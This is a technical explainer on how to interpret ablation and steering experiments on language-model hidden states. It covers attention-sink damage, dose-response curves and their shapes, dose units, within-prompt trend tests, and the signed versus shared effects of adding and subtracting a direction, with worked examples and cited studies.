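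Armstrong estimated a direction from the difference between the states after "Yes" and after "No". Replacing the projection along it at every token, across a band of layers, left at most 14% of the shift in the 19 models with instruction training. Doing the same with a random direction in the same layers left at least 75%. The information along the estimated direction was therefore important for this effect, but the damage to ordinary text varied widely between models. Perplexity on Wikipedia passages rose by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 models and by 15% to 86% in another four. In Gemma-2-27B it rose 15.4-fold, and the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by 23 percentage points.

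Most of this damage came from the first token. In many transformers, attention heads place much of their weight on that token, which researchers call the attention sink. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to. When none of them is relevant, the head can place most of the weight on the first token without harm. Suppose a head gives the first token an attention score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. The weight on the first token is e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88%. If an edit to the first token's state lowers its score to 2, its weight falls to 27%. The combined weight on the other tokens rises from 12% to 73%, so the head brings in information from tokens it would mostly have ignored. This can happen at every later position in the text.

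Armstrong repeated the ablation with the first token left unedited:

| Model | Perplexity relative to normal, all tokens edited | First token left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 15.40 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.86 | 1.003 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.81 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.44 | 1.013 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.15 | 1.003 |

The narrower edit removed the first answer's influence just as well, leaving at most 14% of it. This makes sense because tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens. The first token comes before the answer, so its state can't contain any information about the answer. Any harm from editing that token therefore can't have come from losing such information.

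Other remedies were much less effective. Armstrong tried weaker edits and narrower bands of layers, choosing the combination that damaged the text least while still removing at least 80% of the effect. Perplexity in Gemma-2-27B still rose to 3.9 times its normal value. When every token with an unusually long hidden state was left unedited, instead of just the first token, perplexity was still 2.6 times normal.

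The best predictor of which models the removal would damage was how closely the direction aligned with the first principal component of the hidden states on ordinary text, which is the direction along which those states vary most. Across the 19 models, the squared cosine between the direction and this component had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the rise in perplexity.

The first principal component is easy to confuse with the common mode, but they are nearly at right angles in the three models where Dang and Ngo compared them, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.22. The common mode describes where the states are on average, and the principal component how they differ from that average. Replacing a projection by its average leaves the common mode alone and removes the variation. The average squared distance that such an edit moves the states is

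Var(h·u) = v₁cos²θ₁ + v₂cos²θ₂ + …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the angles between u and each of them. When v₁ is much larger than the others, even moderate alignment with the first component makes the edit large. In Gemma-2-27B, the variance along Armstrong's direction was 63 times that of an average direction. In the other instruction-trained models, it was 2 to 23 times.

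This explains damage at ordinary tokens well, and it fits the 10% rise that remained in Gemma-2-27B when Armstrong left the first token unedited. It is less clear why alignment should also predict damage that comes mostly from the first token. Armstrong excluded that token when calculating the principal component, and the distance the edit moved it was uncorrelated with the damage (correlation 0.01). Alignment helps identify risky directions, but leaving the first token unedited tests more directly where the damage comes from.

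### Directions that carry other properties

Sometimes removing a direction damages text because the direction also carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. Even an optimal replacement value doesn't prevent this, because it still deletes all the information along the direction.

The "angry" direction in Dang and Ngo's stories is a clear example. In all eight models, the tokens it affected most were closing quotation marks, often together with a question mark or exclamation mark. Angry characters in these stories tend to shout, so anger and dialogue occurred together in the texts used to estimate the direction. When Dang and Ngo removed it, the models wrote less dialogue and expressed the anger in the narration instead. Ratings of how angry the stories were hardly changed. In one version of the edit, at s = 3, they fell from 90% to 88% in Qwen2.5-7B, stayed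 at 75% in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 90% to 85% in Gemma-2-9B. The Qwen model's use of angry words rose from 1.6 to 2.5 per hundred. Readers might well find the stories worse with less dialogue, but that would not show that good storytelling depends on a representation of anger.

Across the four emotions, full ablation reduced the number of emotion words by 17%, but the share of stories in which a judge recognised the intended emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points. These are averages over three models and three versions of the edit, with 40 stories for each combination. The judge recognised the intended emotion in only 57% to 93% of unedited stories. Still, the gap suggests that the directions affected word choice more than the story's overall emotion. Counting emotion words would therefore have overestimated the effect on emotion. This applies to edits at the last layer, where the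 model has already done most of its processing. Removing a direction from the middle layers might change the emotion itself.

Armstrong's direction also carried more than the memory of an earlier answer. Even when the first token was left unedited, removing the direction reversed 34% of the answers to single questions in Qwen3-4B and 40% in Qwen3-1.7B, where there was no earlier answer to remember. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. In 16 of the 19 models, at least 90% of the answers to single questions stayed the same, so how much this tendency overlaps with the memory of an earlier answer depends on the model.

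The damage was more visible in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a study of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain injury or disease. The researchers had 11 models read transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The difference between the average hidden states gave a direction for aphasia in general and one for each of two types, Broca's and Wernicke's. The researchers then removed a direction after every layer while an intact model did the same task.

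The edit changed the answer in all 54 cases, as even a small disturbance might. But 20 of the edited answers also failed a simple fluency check for loops and for text that wasn't mostly dictionary words. All of the unedited answers passed.

A model probably doesn't need a representation of aphasia to retell Cinderella, so the damage from removing the aphasia direction probably has another cause. The direction separates disordered speech from fluent speech, so removing it may have taken away something that fluent writing uses. It was also very close to the first principal component of the transcripts' hidden states, with an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.96 depending on the model and task. Ablating it therefore removed the largest source of variation among the transcripts, which could include sentence length and vocabulary range as well as the disorder.

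In three cases, removing the aphasia direction made an intact model's answer look aphasic. For Qwen3.5-9B on the sandwich task, the probability of aphasia assigned by a classifier trained on the transcripts rose from 0.006 to 0.848. One possible reason is that fluent text has a negative projection on this direction, so setting the projection to zero moves the state towards the aphasic side. Damage to the first token could also have contributed, since the formula for the edit applies to every state, including the first token's.

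The study compared its directions with random ones only in models whose attention heads the researchers had already disabled to imitate aphasia. Both kinds of ablation usually stopped the imitation. When it stopped, 111 of 151 answers were fluent with a random direction removed, compared with 18 of 53 with the aphasia direction removed. The researchers didn't record how much each ablation removed from the hidden states, and ablating a random direction usually removes very little. The size of the removal might therefore explain the broken answers from the intact models, and an equally large removal along an unrelated direction could have broken just as many.

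## What does a dose-response curve add, and what can its shape show?

Comparing full ablation with no edit gives a single difference, which could come from a bad replacement value as easily as from lost information. Researchers learn more by running the edit at several strengths and plotting the outcome against the dose. This dose-response curve shows whether an effect appears at only one strength, and where the text starts to break down. It is much less useful for distinguishing the loss of a property from general damage, because general damage also grows with the dose.

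### The biological gradient

The reasoning comes from epidemiology. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. One, the biological gradient, was that more exposure goes with more disease. His example was that the death rate from lung cancer rises with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Hill thought this added a great deal to the simpler fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

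Hill regarded none of the nine as proof or as essential. Heavy smokers buy more matches, so lung cancer should rise with the number of matches a person buys, even though matches don't cause it. A cause can also lack a steady gradient. Some poisons do nothing below a threshold, and both too little and too much vitamin A are harmful.

In an ablation experiment the researcher sets the dose, so no third factor can influence both the dose and the text, as smoking influences both match-buying and lung cancer. But a higher dose removes more of the property and also moves the hidden states further from those the later layers processed in training. Either effect could make the text steadily worse.

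A graded effect helps rule out a chance result at one strength. If a researcher tries eight strengths and stories get worse at only one of them, that result may be noise. If the scores at five strengths were independent noise, they would fall in the predicted order only about once in 120 tries. However, researchers normally use the same prompts and the same estimated direction at every strength. If the direction happens to be disruptive, it will be disruptive at all of them, and testing more strengths won't reveal the problem.

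A score can rise with steering strength even when the output is unintelligible. LAION's *What is written in the activations* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a speech model that acts out emotions. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets and models, estimated one vector from the difference between high-quality and low-quality recordings and added it at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the length of the hidden state. The score for the requested emotion rose from 0.458 without steering to 0.496, 0.513 and 0.548. But at all three strengths the audio was unintelligible, and a speech recogniser made more errors than the script had words, so the rising scores were not evidence of more emotional speech.

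### Why many directions give a flat start and a rising loss

Ablating many directions, including irrelevant ones, should produce a loss curve that starts flat and then rises. So if ablating a direction at every layer barely changes a model's training loss at s = 0.1, raises it noticeably at 0.5 and sharply at 1, that pattern alone doesn't show that the model relies on the direction.

In most transformers, each contribution to the residual stream comes out of a weight matrix. Shrinking every contribution's component along u by a fraction s therefore has the same effect as changing those matrices a little. Let θ be all the model's weights and Δ the change in them at s = 1. For small s, the loss is

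L(θ + sΔ) ≈ L(θ) + s(g·Δ) + ½s²(ΔᵀHΔ)

where g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Training pushes g towards zero. At a minimum of the loss g is zero, so the middle term vanishes whatever Δ is, and the last term can't be negative. Any harm then grows with the square of the dose, so that doubling a small dose quadruples it.

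Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved a version of this for additive steering. They used a simplified model that reproduces the next-token frequencies of its training data exactly. In this model, steering adds αM(z) to the score of each token z, up to a constant that doesn't matter. M(z) measures how much more likely the token is after contexts with the concept than after contexts without it. The increase in loss for small α is

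ΔL ≈ ½α² Σ πⱼ Varⱼ(M)

where πⱼ is the share of context j in the data and Varⱼ(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that can follow it. There is no term in α alone because its coefficient is the model's average of M minus the data's average of M. In a perfectly trained model the two averages are equal, and this would be just as true if M came from a random direction.

Suppose only two tokens can come next, each with probability 0.5, and the target direction has M = 1 for one and −1 for the other. The loss rises by 0.005 at α = 0.1, by 0.020 at α = 0.2 and by 0.43 at α = 1. For a control direction with M = 0.5 and −0.5, the loss rises by 0.005 at α = 0.2. The control's curve is the target's curve stretched to twice the width, so shape alone can't distinguish the two directions. The evidence is the gap between the curves at the same dose. Stretching the dose axis can create such a gap, so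 the target and control edits need to be matched in how much they disturb the model.

The argument depends on three conditions. The model must have converged, but developers usually stop training large models while the loss is still falling slowly. The test text must come from the training distribution, which isn't true of most prompts in a steering experiment. And the outcome must be the training loss. Training doesn't minimise a reader's rating of how story-like the text is, so even small doses can lower that rating in direct proportion to their size. The approximation still seems to hold well for ordinary prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the loss of eleven language models on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the loss had a flat bottom near α = 0 and rose on both sides.

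### A steady curve that counted against a hypothesis

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used a dose-response curve to test whether a particular direction was causing a model's mistakes. The model had to complete sentences that name two people, one of them twice. If Mary and John go shopping and John then hands someone a drink, the missing name should be Mary. They studied Pythia 160M, a small model with copies available from many stages of its training. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, it chose the correct name over the repeated one in only 31.7% of cases.

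One possible cause was a direction, found at the name's second mention, that separates repeated names from new ones. If this direction was producing the wrong answers, subtracting more of it should have made the model more accurate. Dahiya and Blondin found the opposite:

| Multiple of the direction subtracted | Accuracy | Score of the right name minus score of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.317 | −0.753 |
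| 0.5 | 0.297 | −0.807 |
| 1 | 0.290 | −0.859 |
| 2 | 0.270 | −0.954 |
| 4 | 0.230 | −1.072 |

The number of right answers on the 300 prompts fell from 95 to 69. General damage probably doesn't explain the drop, because the model was already doing worse than guessing, and scrambling its output should usually bring it closer to 50%. Replacing the whole hidden state at the second mention with a random vector improved the score difference from −0.753 to +0.167, so something at that token was harmful, but apparently not this direction.

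Doubling the dose from 0.5 to 1 roughly doubled the change in the score difference, from −0.054 to −0.106, so the curve doesn't start flat. A squared effect would have quadrupled the change. The roughly linear response is unsurprising because the score difference isn't the training loss and the model was far from the end of its training.

Edits along shuffled-label directions, directions orthogonal to the target and random directions all left accuracy roughly unchanged. Dahiya and Blondin scaled every direction to length one, which makes the comparison fair if the edit subtracts a fixed vector. If it instead subtracts a multiple of the state's projection onto that direction, the random edits were much weaker than the target edit. They also fitted the direction on the same prompts they tested. Neither problem would make a harmful direction look helpful, so the evidence against the hypothesis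 is fairly good, but the evidence that the model specifically uses the direction to choose the right name is weaker.

### What the different shapes can mean

A steady curve like this one is the easiest to interpret because the effect has the same sign at every dose. Other shapes are more ambiguous, and some result from how the researcher measures the outcome.

A dose-response curve may show no change in the text below some threshold, even if smaller doses already change the model's token probabilities. If the model always writes its most likely token, the text can't change until another token becomes more likely. Sampling can hide small changes too, because a concept's words can become many times more likely and still be too rare to turn up in a sample, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out. Recording the token probabilities as well as the text would show whether doses below the threshold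 had an effect.

Saturation, where the curve flattens out, often means only that a score has reached its limit. Suppose that steering with strength α adds 2α to the score of "pleased" and 3α to the score of "ecstatic", and leaves the score of "the" unchanged. With invented starting probabilities, the result is:

| Token | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 90% | 51% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
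| pleased | 9% | 38% | 50% | 31% | 14% |
| ecstatic | 1% | 11% | 41% | 69% | 86% |

The two happy words together rise from 10% to 49%, 91%, 99% and nearly 100%, which is a saturating curve. "Pleased" alone rises and then falls, because "ecstatic" gains faster. A researcher who tracked only "pleased" might think the concept had weakened at high doses.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, the probabilities of most tokens follow a curve with a single peak, while the total probability of the target concept keeps rising in an S-shape. In real models, they had another language model judge whether sampled text contained a concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, with some exceptions where punctuation had become the most likely token and the text degenerated.

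A plateau can also mean that the model's output no longer depends on its prompt. Because transformers rescale the final hidden state, a large enough added vector outweighs everything else in it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the next-token probabilities then approach fixed values that depend on the vector but not on the prompt, and the loss levels off at a high value. An easy check is to give the steered model two unrelated prompts and compare the answers.

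When a score rises and then falls, or peaks near the unedited model, you have to read the generated text to find out why. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give three examples from Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. Steering one feature had a steady effect. Another seemed to have a peak, but the score fell only because the text broke down. The third feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model explained that it was only an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a coefficient of 500, its answers read like a contemplative philosopher's instead, and at 1,000 the disclaimers were gone.

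Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so this case is partly a change of behaviour and partly breakdown. But with a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B, at a coefficient of −200, the model replaced its disclaimers with a collective "we" and the text passed every coherence check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had to add a measure of vocabulary variety to these checks because the usual tests for loops and abnormal length had found no degenerate text at some settings where variety was a third of normal.

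A steering grid lays out such experiments in a table, with coefficients along the top and a row for each feature, combination of features or random direction being steered. Each row gives a dose-response curve, and each column compares edits at one coefficient. In Qwen, subtracting any one of three related features at a coefficient of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but subtracting all three at 500 filled some of these texts with placeholder words.

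The three features together make a vector with a length of about 955 at a coefficient of 500, which is longer than any one of them alone, so part of this contrast could come from size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared the joint edit with random directions at a coefficient of 1,000, which changed the state's length and angle about as much as the joint edit did. A detector for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 completions under the joint edit and 6 of 2,400 under the random directions.

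Hewitt trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, each at a different size of the vector. A dose-response curve for any one of these tasks should rise and then fall, even though the model still works. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but steered towards an unrelated third task when added together. Directions estimated in ordinary ways may behave more predictably than these optimised vectors, but the results are a reason not to infer the effect of a large dose from that of a small one, or the combined effect of two edits from their separate effects.

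### Midpoints and plateaus

Pharmacologists summarise an S-shaped curve with four numbers, and the same summary works for steering. In its usual form the curve is

r(x) = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) / (1 + (m/x)ᵏ)

Here x is the dose, r₀ the response at zero dose, r₁ the plateau at high doses, k the steepness and m the midpoint, the dose at which the response is halfway between r₀ and r₁. With r₀ = 0, r₁ = 1, m = 10 and k = 2, the response is 0.2 at a dose of 5, 0.5 at 10 and 0.8 at 20. A treatment with a low midpoint is potent, meaning that a small dose is enough. One with a high plateau has high efficacy, meaning that some dose can produce a large effect.

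Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, used such curves to test whether a steering strength chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent, calling tools over several turns. The behaviour was refusal, and in these four models Pinto steered towards more of it:

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent midpoint as a share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
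| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, the agent needed less than two-thirds of the chat dose. The increase in Llama is less certain, because its interval includes zero when Pinto leaves out the highest doses. The plateaus were nearly the same in chat and agent settings. Pinto therefore interprets the main difference as one of potency, but doesn't conclude that the attainable effects were equal.

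A measurement at one dose would have been misleading, because either model could look as though the agent setting strengthened or weakened the steering, depending on the dose. Across the doses tested, the ratio of the effect in the agent to the effect in chat fell from 10.05 to 0.835 in Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 0.067 to 1.108 in Llama. At low doses, a small shift in the midpoint can make the ratio very large or very small, because one curve has started to rise and the other hasn't. At high doses, both curves have flattened and the ratio is close to 1.

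The fitted curve can also be meaningless if the doses extend past the point where the text breaks down. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent raised the refusal rate by 0.995 from the unsteered rate at a dose of 30, but lowered it by 0.005 at 43. Pinto calculated these changes only from coherent outputs. At dose 30, 23% of outputs were coherent, but at 43 only 1% were, so the apparent reversal is based on two of about 200 outputs.

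The two outputs at this point agreed, so they had no measurable spread, and the fitting program treated the point as one of the most precise and gave it a large weight. It fitted a falling curve with a midpoint of 37.1, a dose that Pinto never ran. This made the midpoint seem 20.4 higher in the agent than in chat, but the observed responses first crossed 0.5 at a dose 3.6 lower in the agent. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions, although it showed the largest shift toward a higher midpoint in the agent.

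### What one unit of dose means

The midpoints for Llama and Gemma differ by a factor of several hundred, but this says little about how easy the models are to steer. The coefficient α is a length, and typical hidden states have very different lengths in different models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length over all the prompt tokens at the layer they steered:

| Model | Average length of the hidden state | A coefficient of 35 as a share of it |
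|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 100% |

The share also changes within a single run. In Qwen, a coefficient of 1,000 was 63% of the norm of a typical prompt token's state but 119% of the norm of a typical generated token's state, which averaged about 840.

Dividing the dose α by the length of the hidden state makes doses more comparable, but not fully. In six of Pinto's cases, the largest chat midpoint was 479 times the smallest before this division and 22 times after it. The choice of unit can also create false patterns. Across seven cases, Pinto found a correlation of 0.89 between the difference in two curves' plateaus and the disagreement between two estimates of the midpoint shift. When Pinto expressed the disagreement as a fraction instead of in raw dose units, the correlation fell to 0.32 and was no longer statistically clear.

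Aparin and Gaintseva point out that one coefficient changes both the angle and the length of the state. If u is at right angles to the state and α = 50, adding αu to a state of length 100 gives it a cosine of 0.45 to u and a length of 112. A state of length 200 gets a cosine of 0.24 and a length of 206. They recommend setting the angle and the length separately. Doing so matters more in some models than in others, because at most layers the length of the last prompt token's state varied much more from text to text in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen.

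Comparisons between layers have the same problem. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) recorded the smallest coefficient at which each of many features raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, with coefficients up to 20, 3% of features failed to reach this threshold at layer 20, compared with 46% at layer 36. Hidden states usually grow longer as more layers add to them, so a coefficient of 20 was probably a smaller relative dose at layer 36. Features that missed the threshold may have needed a larger dose, so the result doesn't show that they had no effect.

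For ablation, s is the fraction of the projection that the edit removes. Projections differ between directions and layers, so the same s can remove different amounts. Repeated edits also compound. If a researcher halves the projection of the running sum after each of ten layers, only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the component present at the start remains, so s = 0.5 almost fully removes anything written early on. Halving each layer's contribution once gives a true half dose.

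A dose-response curve needs small enough doses as well as a sensible unit. LAION measured strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, but the smallest strength it tried was 0.5. The speech recogniser's error rate was 0.094 without steering. With an emotion vector added, it was 1.14 at a strength of 0.5, 1.08 at 1 and 0.99 at 2. With a random vector, it was 0.95, 2.07 and 1.00 at the same strengths. The random vector did less harm than the emotion vector at 0.5 and more at 1, so the order of the two isn't informative. Steering failed at the strengths LAION tested, and only tests at smaller doses could show whether there is a useful range below 0.5 or the speech breaks down almost immediately.

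### Trends within prompts

The best way to test for a trend is to run every prompt at every dose, so that differences between prompts cancel out. For prompt i, let yᵢⱼ be the score at dose xⱼ. The slope of the prompt's own trend line is

bᵢ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ) / Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average dose and ȳᵢ the prompt's average score. The researcher does the same with a matched control and subtracts, which gives one difference per prompt:

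dᵢ = bᵢ(target) − bᵢ(control)

If the target and the control had the same effect, the difference between them on each prompt would be as likely to be positive as negative. One can therefore flip the signs of these differences at random thousands of times and count how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Forty prompts at six doses count as 40 observations, not 240, because scores from the same prompt aren't independent. Page's trend test is an alternative that uses only how the doses rank within each prompt.

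A slope can miss an effect that changes direction as the dose increases. For example, scores of 5, 8 and 5 at three equally spaced doses have a slope of zero. To show that the target is unusual among directions, the researcher needs many controls, not just more prompts, because any one control might have an unusually small effect. If the target were the same kind of direction as 20 controls, it would have the steepest average slope of the 21 about 5% of the time.

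Even a convincing average trend may not describe any individual prompt. In these invented scores, three stories get worse as the dose rises and one gets better:

| Prompt | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 4 | −4 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 8 | +4 |
| Average | 6.25 | 5.25 | 4.25 | −2 |

The average falls in a straight line with a slope of −2, but no individual prompt has that slope. A reader who saw only the average would reasonably assume that the edit makes every story a little worse.

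This happens often in practice. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered the chat model Llama-2-7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering made the intended answers more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Braun and colleagues compared the model's scores for each question's two answers without sampling any text, so random sampling can't explain the reversals, though some may have been very small.

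Reversals were rarer for behaviours where the training pairs differed in similar directions. When the pairs pointed in many directions, their average described few of them well. In an ablation study, a high share of reversals would likewise suggest that the direction combines several things that matter for different prompts. With generated text, sampling noise will cause some apparent reversals, so the researcher needs several outputs per prompt at each dose to estimate how many are real.

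An average can also make a sudden change look gradual. If ten stories each collapse abruptly, the first at s = 0.1, the second at s = 0.2, and so on up to s = 1, their average quality falls in ten even steps. The curve looks as if every story is slowly getting worse, but it reflects only how many have collapsed at each dose. Plotting a separate line for each prompt shows the sudden drops.

Removing broken outputs before averaging hides damage at any single dose and also distorts the curve, because the set of remaining prompts changes with the dose. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of outputs at one layer as degenerate. The prompts that still produce usable outputs under a strong edit are probably the ones it affects least, so their average can level off or recover even as the edit damages more outputs. It is fairer to compute the trend only over doses where nearly all prompts still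 produce readable text.

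## What does it mean when adding and subtracting a direction have unequal effects?

Stronger edits tend to do more general damage, so varying the dose can't fully separate damage from the effect of a concept. Reversing the edit helps because adding αu and adding −αu move every hidden state the same distance in opposite directions, so any difference between the two results must come from the sign. This comparison requires additive steering, since ablating u and ablating −u are the same edit.

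The two edited states usually still differ in length, and the two edits turn the original state through different angles. Because changing the sign also causes these differences, unequal effects on the output aren't necessarily due to the concept.

### The signed part and the shared part

Let y₀ be the score of the unedited text, y₊ the score after adding αu and y₋ the score after subtracting it. Two numbers summarise the result:

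signed part = (y₊ − y₋) / 2
shared part = (y₊ + y₋) / 2 − y₀

Suppose a model's stories score 70 unedited, 66 after adding a direction and 40 after subtracting it. The signed part is (66 − 40)/2 = 13. The two edited scores average 53, so the shared part is 53 − 70 = −17. Adding the direction therefore gives 70 − 17 + 13 = 66, and subtracting it gives 70 − 17 − 13 = 40.

Compared with the unedited text, adding the direction lowers the score by 4 points and subtracting it lowers the score by 30. This could happen if any edit of this size lowers the score by 17 points, and the direction itself has a 13-point effect that raises the score when added and lowers it when subtracted. Someone who compared each edit only with the unedited text might miss this possibility and conclude that adding does almost nothing and that subtracting removes something the stories need.

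The split doesn't show where either part comes from. The shared part may be damage that any edit of this size would do. It may also reflect a ceiling, if 70 is about as high as this model's stories ever score and adding the direction can't raise the score further. Or the response may be curved, with stories scoring best at the usual amount of the property and worse with either more or less of it.

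The signed part can also mislead. If subtracting breaks more of the text than adding does, the signed part includes half of the extra breakage, even if the direction is unrelated to stories.

### One curve, three patterns

For small doses, a smooth score is approximately

y(α) ≈ y₀ + aα + ½bα²

where a is the slope at zero dose and b the curvature. The signed part is then aα and the shared part ½bα². Halving the dose halves the signed part but quarters the shared part, so the balance between them depends on the dose. With a = 4 and b = −4, for example, the changes from the unedited score are:

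| Dose α | Adding | Subtracting | Signed part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | +2 | −6 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −16 | 8 | −8 |
| 3 | −6 | −30 | 12 | −18 |

At doses of 0.5 and 1, adding and subtracting the direction have opposite effects. At 2, only subtracting has an effect, and at 3 both do harm. A researcher who tested only one dose could therefore describe the direction in any of three ways, depending on the dose.

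The formula also shows why opposite effects are weak evidence about a concept. At a small enough dose, every direction with a non-zero slope produces them. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state, the slope along u is g·u. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, this is typically about 1/64 of the steepest possible slope. That is small but almost never exactly zero, so with enough prompts even a random direction would show opposite effects. The stronger evidence is a signed part much larger than those of many matched control directions at the same dose. (A fully trained model's training loss is an exception, because its slope is close to zero along every direction and both signs do harm.)

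This affects how to interpret a result in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. Some weak edits meant to bring an unrelated concept into the text also raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the researchers reversed the edits, some of these gains vanished or became losses. They attribute this to an interaction between the added concept and the tested ability rather than to a general effect of small disturbances.

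The reversal is evidence against the idea that any small edit helps, because such a benefit would appear with both signs. But any direction with a non-zero slope would show the same reversal, whatever concept it was named after. Some of the original gains may also have been luck, since the researchers tested many methods at many strengths, and there is no reason to expect the same luck with the reversed edit.

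### Social events in stories

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a model's hidden states at the end of one story event to predict whether the next would be social, meaning that it changes a relationship between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B, a mid-sized chat model, by adding or subtracting the probe's direction while the model responded to the prompt "Write a long story".

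They wrote 100 stories under each condition, with matching random seeds, and another language model labelled the events without knowing which edit each story had received. The strength is a multiple of the standard deviation of the projection in ordinary stories. The first two columns of results give the change in the average percentage of social events, compared with no edit:

| Strength | Adding | Subtracting | Signed part | Shared part |
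|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.85 | −5.62 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| 8 | +3.60 | −13.69 | 8.6 | −5.0 |
| 16 | +17.13 | −24.36 | 20.7 | −3.6 |
| 32 | +26.07 | −32.70 | 29.4 | −3.3 |

The part of the effect that reverses when the edit's sign is reversed grew with the edit's strength, while the part common to both signs never exceeded about 5 points. At strengths 16 and 32, adding and subtracting the direction both clearly shifted the result the intended way.

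Jung and colleagues also compared the edits with a random direction of the same size, at right angles to the social one. At strength 16, adding the social direction scored 23.70 points above the random edit, and subtracting it scored 17.78 points below. The signed part is still 20.7, because the baseline cancels when one edited score is subtracted from the other, but the shared part changes from −3.6 to +3.0. Subtracting therefore looks stronger against unedited text, while adding looks stronger against the random edit.

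The baseline matters because the random direction itself lowered the percentage of social events by 6.58 points (95% interval −11.16 to −1.92). If any disturbance of this size makes stories less social, the random edit is the fairer baseline. But this random direction might happen to point slightly away from social events, in which case its reverse would raise the percentage.

Jung and colleagues used one random direction with one sign, so they can't separate these possibilities. Testing its reverse as well would have separated them for that direction. Averaging over many random directions would also work, because the parts of their effects that flip with sign cancel on average.

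At strength 8, only subtracting the direction had a statistically clear effect compared with no edit. The interval for adding it ran from −1.28 to +8.52, which includes both no effect and a fairly large one, so this result doesn't establish a one-way effect. Compared with the random direction, both adding and subtracting had clear effects at this strength.

An earlier pilot with 30 stories per condition gave the opposite impression at strength 4. Adding raised the percentage by a clear 12.31 points, while the fall of 4.81 points from subtracting could have been chance. In the larger experiment, which reused those 30 seeds, the two effects at strength 4 were almost equal and neither passed the corrected test. One effect passing a significance test while the other fails isn't enough to show asymmetry. It is better to calculate the shared part, (yᵢ₊ + yᵢ₋)/2 − yᵢ₀, for each seed i and check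 whether the average is clearly different from zero.

The large signed part is good evidence that this direction affects what happens in the stories, but it affects more than social events. At strength 16, adding the direction lowered the percentage of events that change the outside world by 9.76 points and the percentage that change a character's thoughts or feelings by 6.97 points. Subtracting it raised the second percentage by 11.62 points. An event can have several labels, so a rise in one percentage doesn't necessarily lower the others. The direction may therefore represent something broader than whether the next event is social.

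### When both signs do harm

The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, even though the probe could predict social events about as well there as in OLMo. With 30 stories per condition, adding or subtracting the direction at strengths up to 4 had no clear effect. At strength 8, adding it lowered the percentage of social events by 11.68 points and subtracting it lowered the percentage by 13.88, which gives a signed part of 1.1 and a shared part of −12.8. The model that labelled the events also labelled 22 of the 30 stories degenerate after adding and 29 after subtracting.

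At strength 16, every story had collapsed under both edits and contained no events. Jung and colleagues score such stories as zero, so both edits lowered the percentage from 23.67 to zero. The signed part is zero because both scores have reached the floor, so it provides no evidence about whether the sign matters. Tests between strengths 4 and 8 might still find a range where the stories remain readable and the signs have opposite effects.

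Adding the random direction at the same strengths produced no degenerate stories in Gemma, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the collapse. This axis seems to be unusually disruptive. If adding and subtracting a direction both do far more harm than matched controls, the model is sensitive to that axis, but the axis doesn't necessarily represent the concept the probe was trained on.

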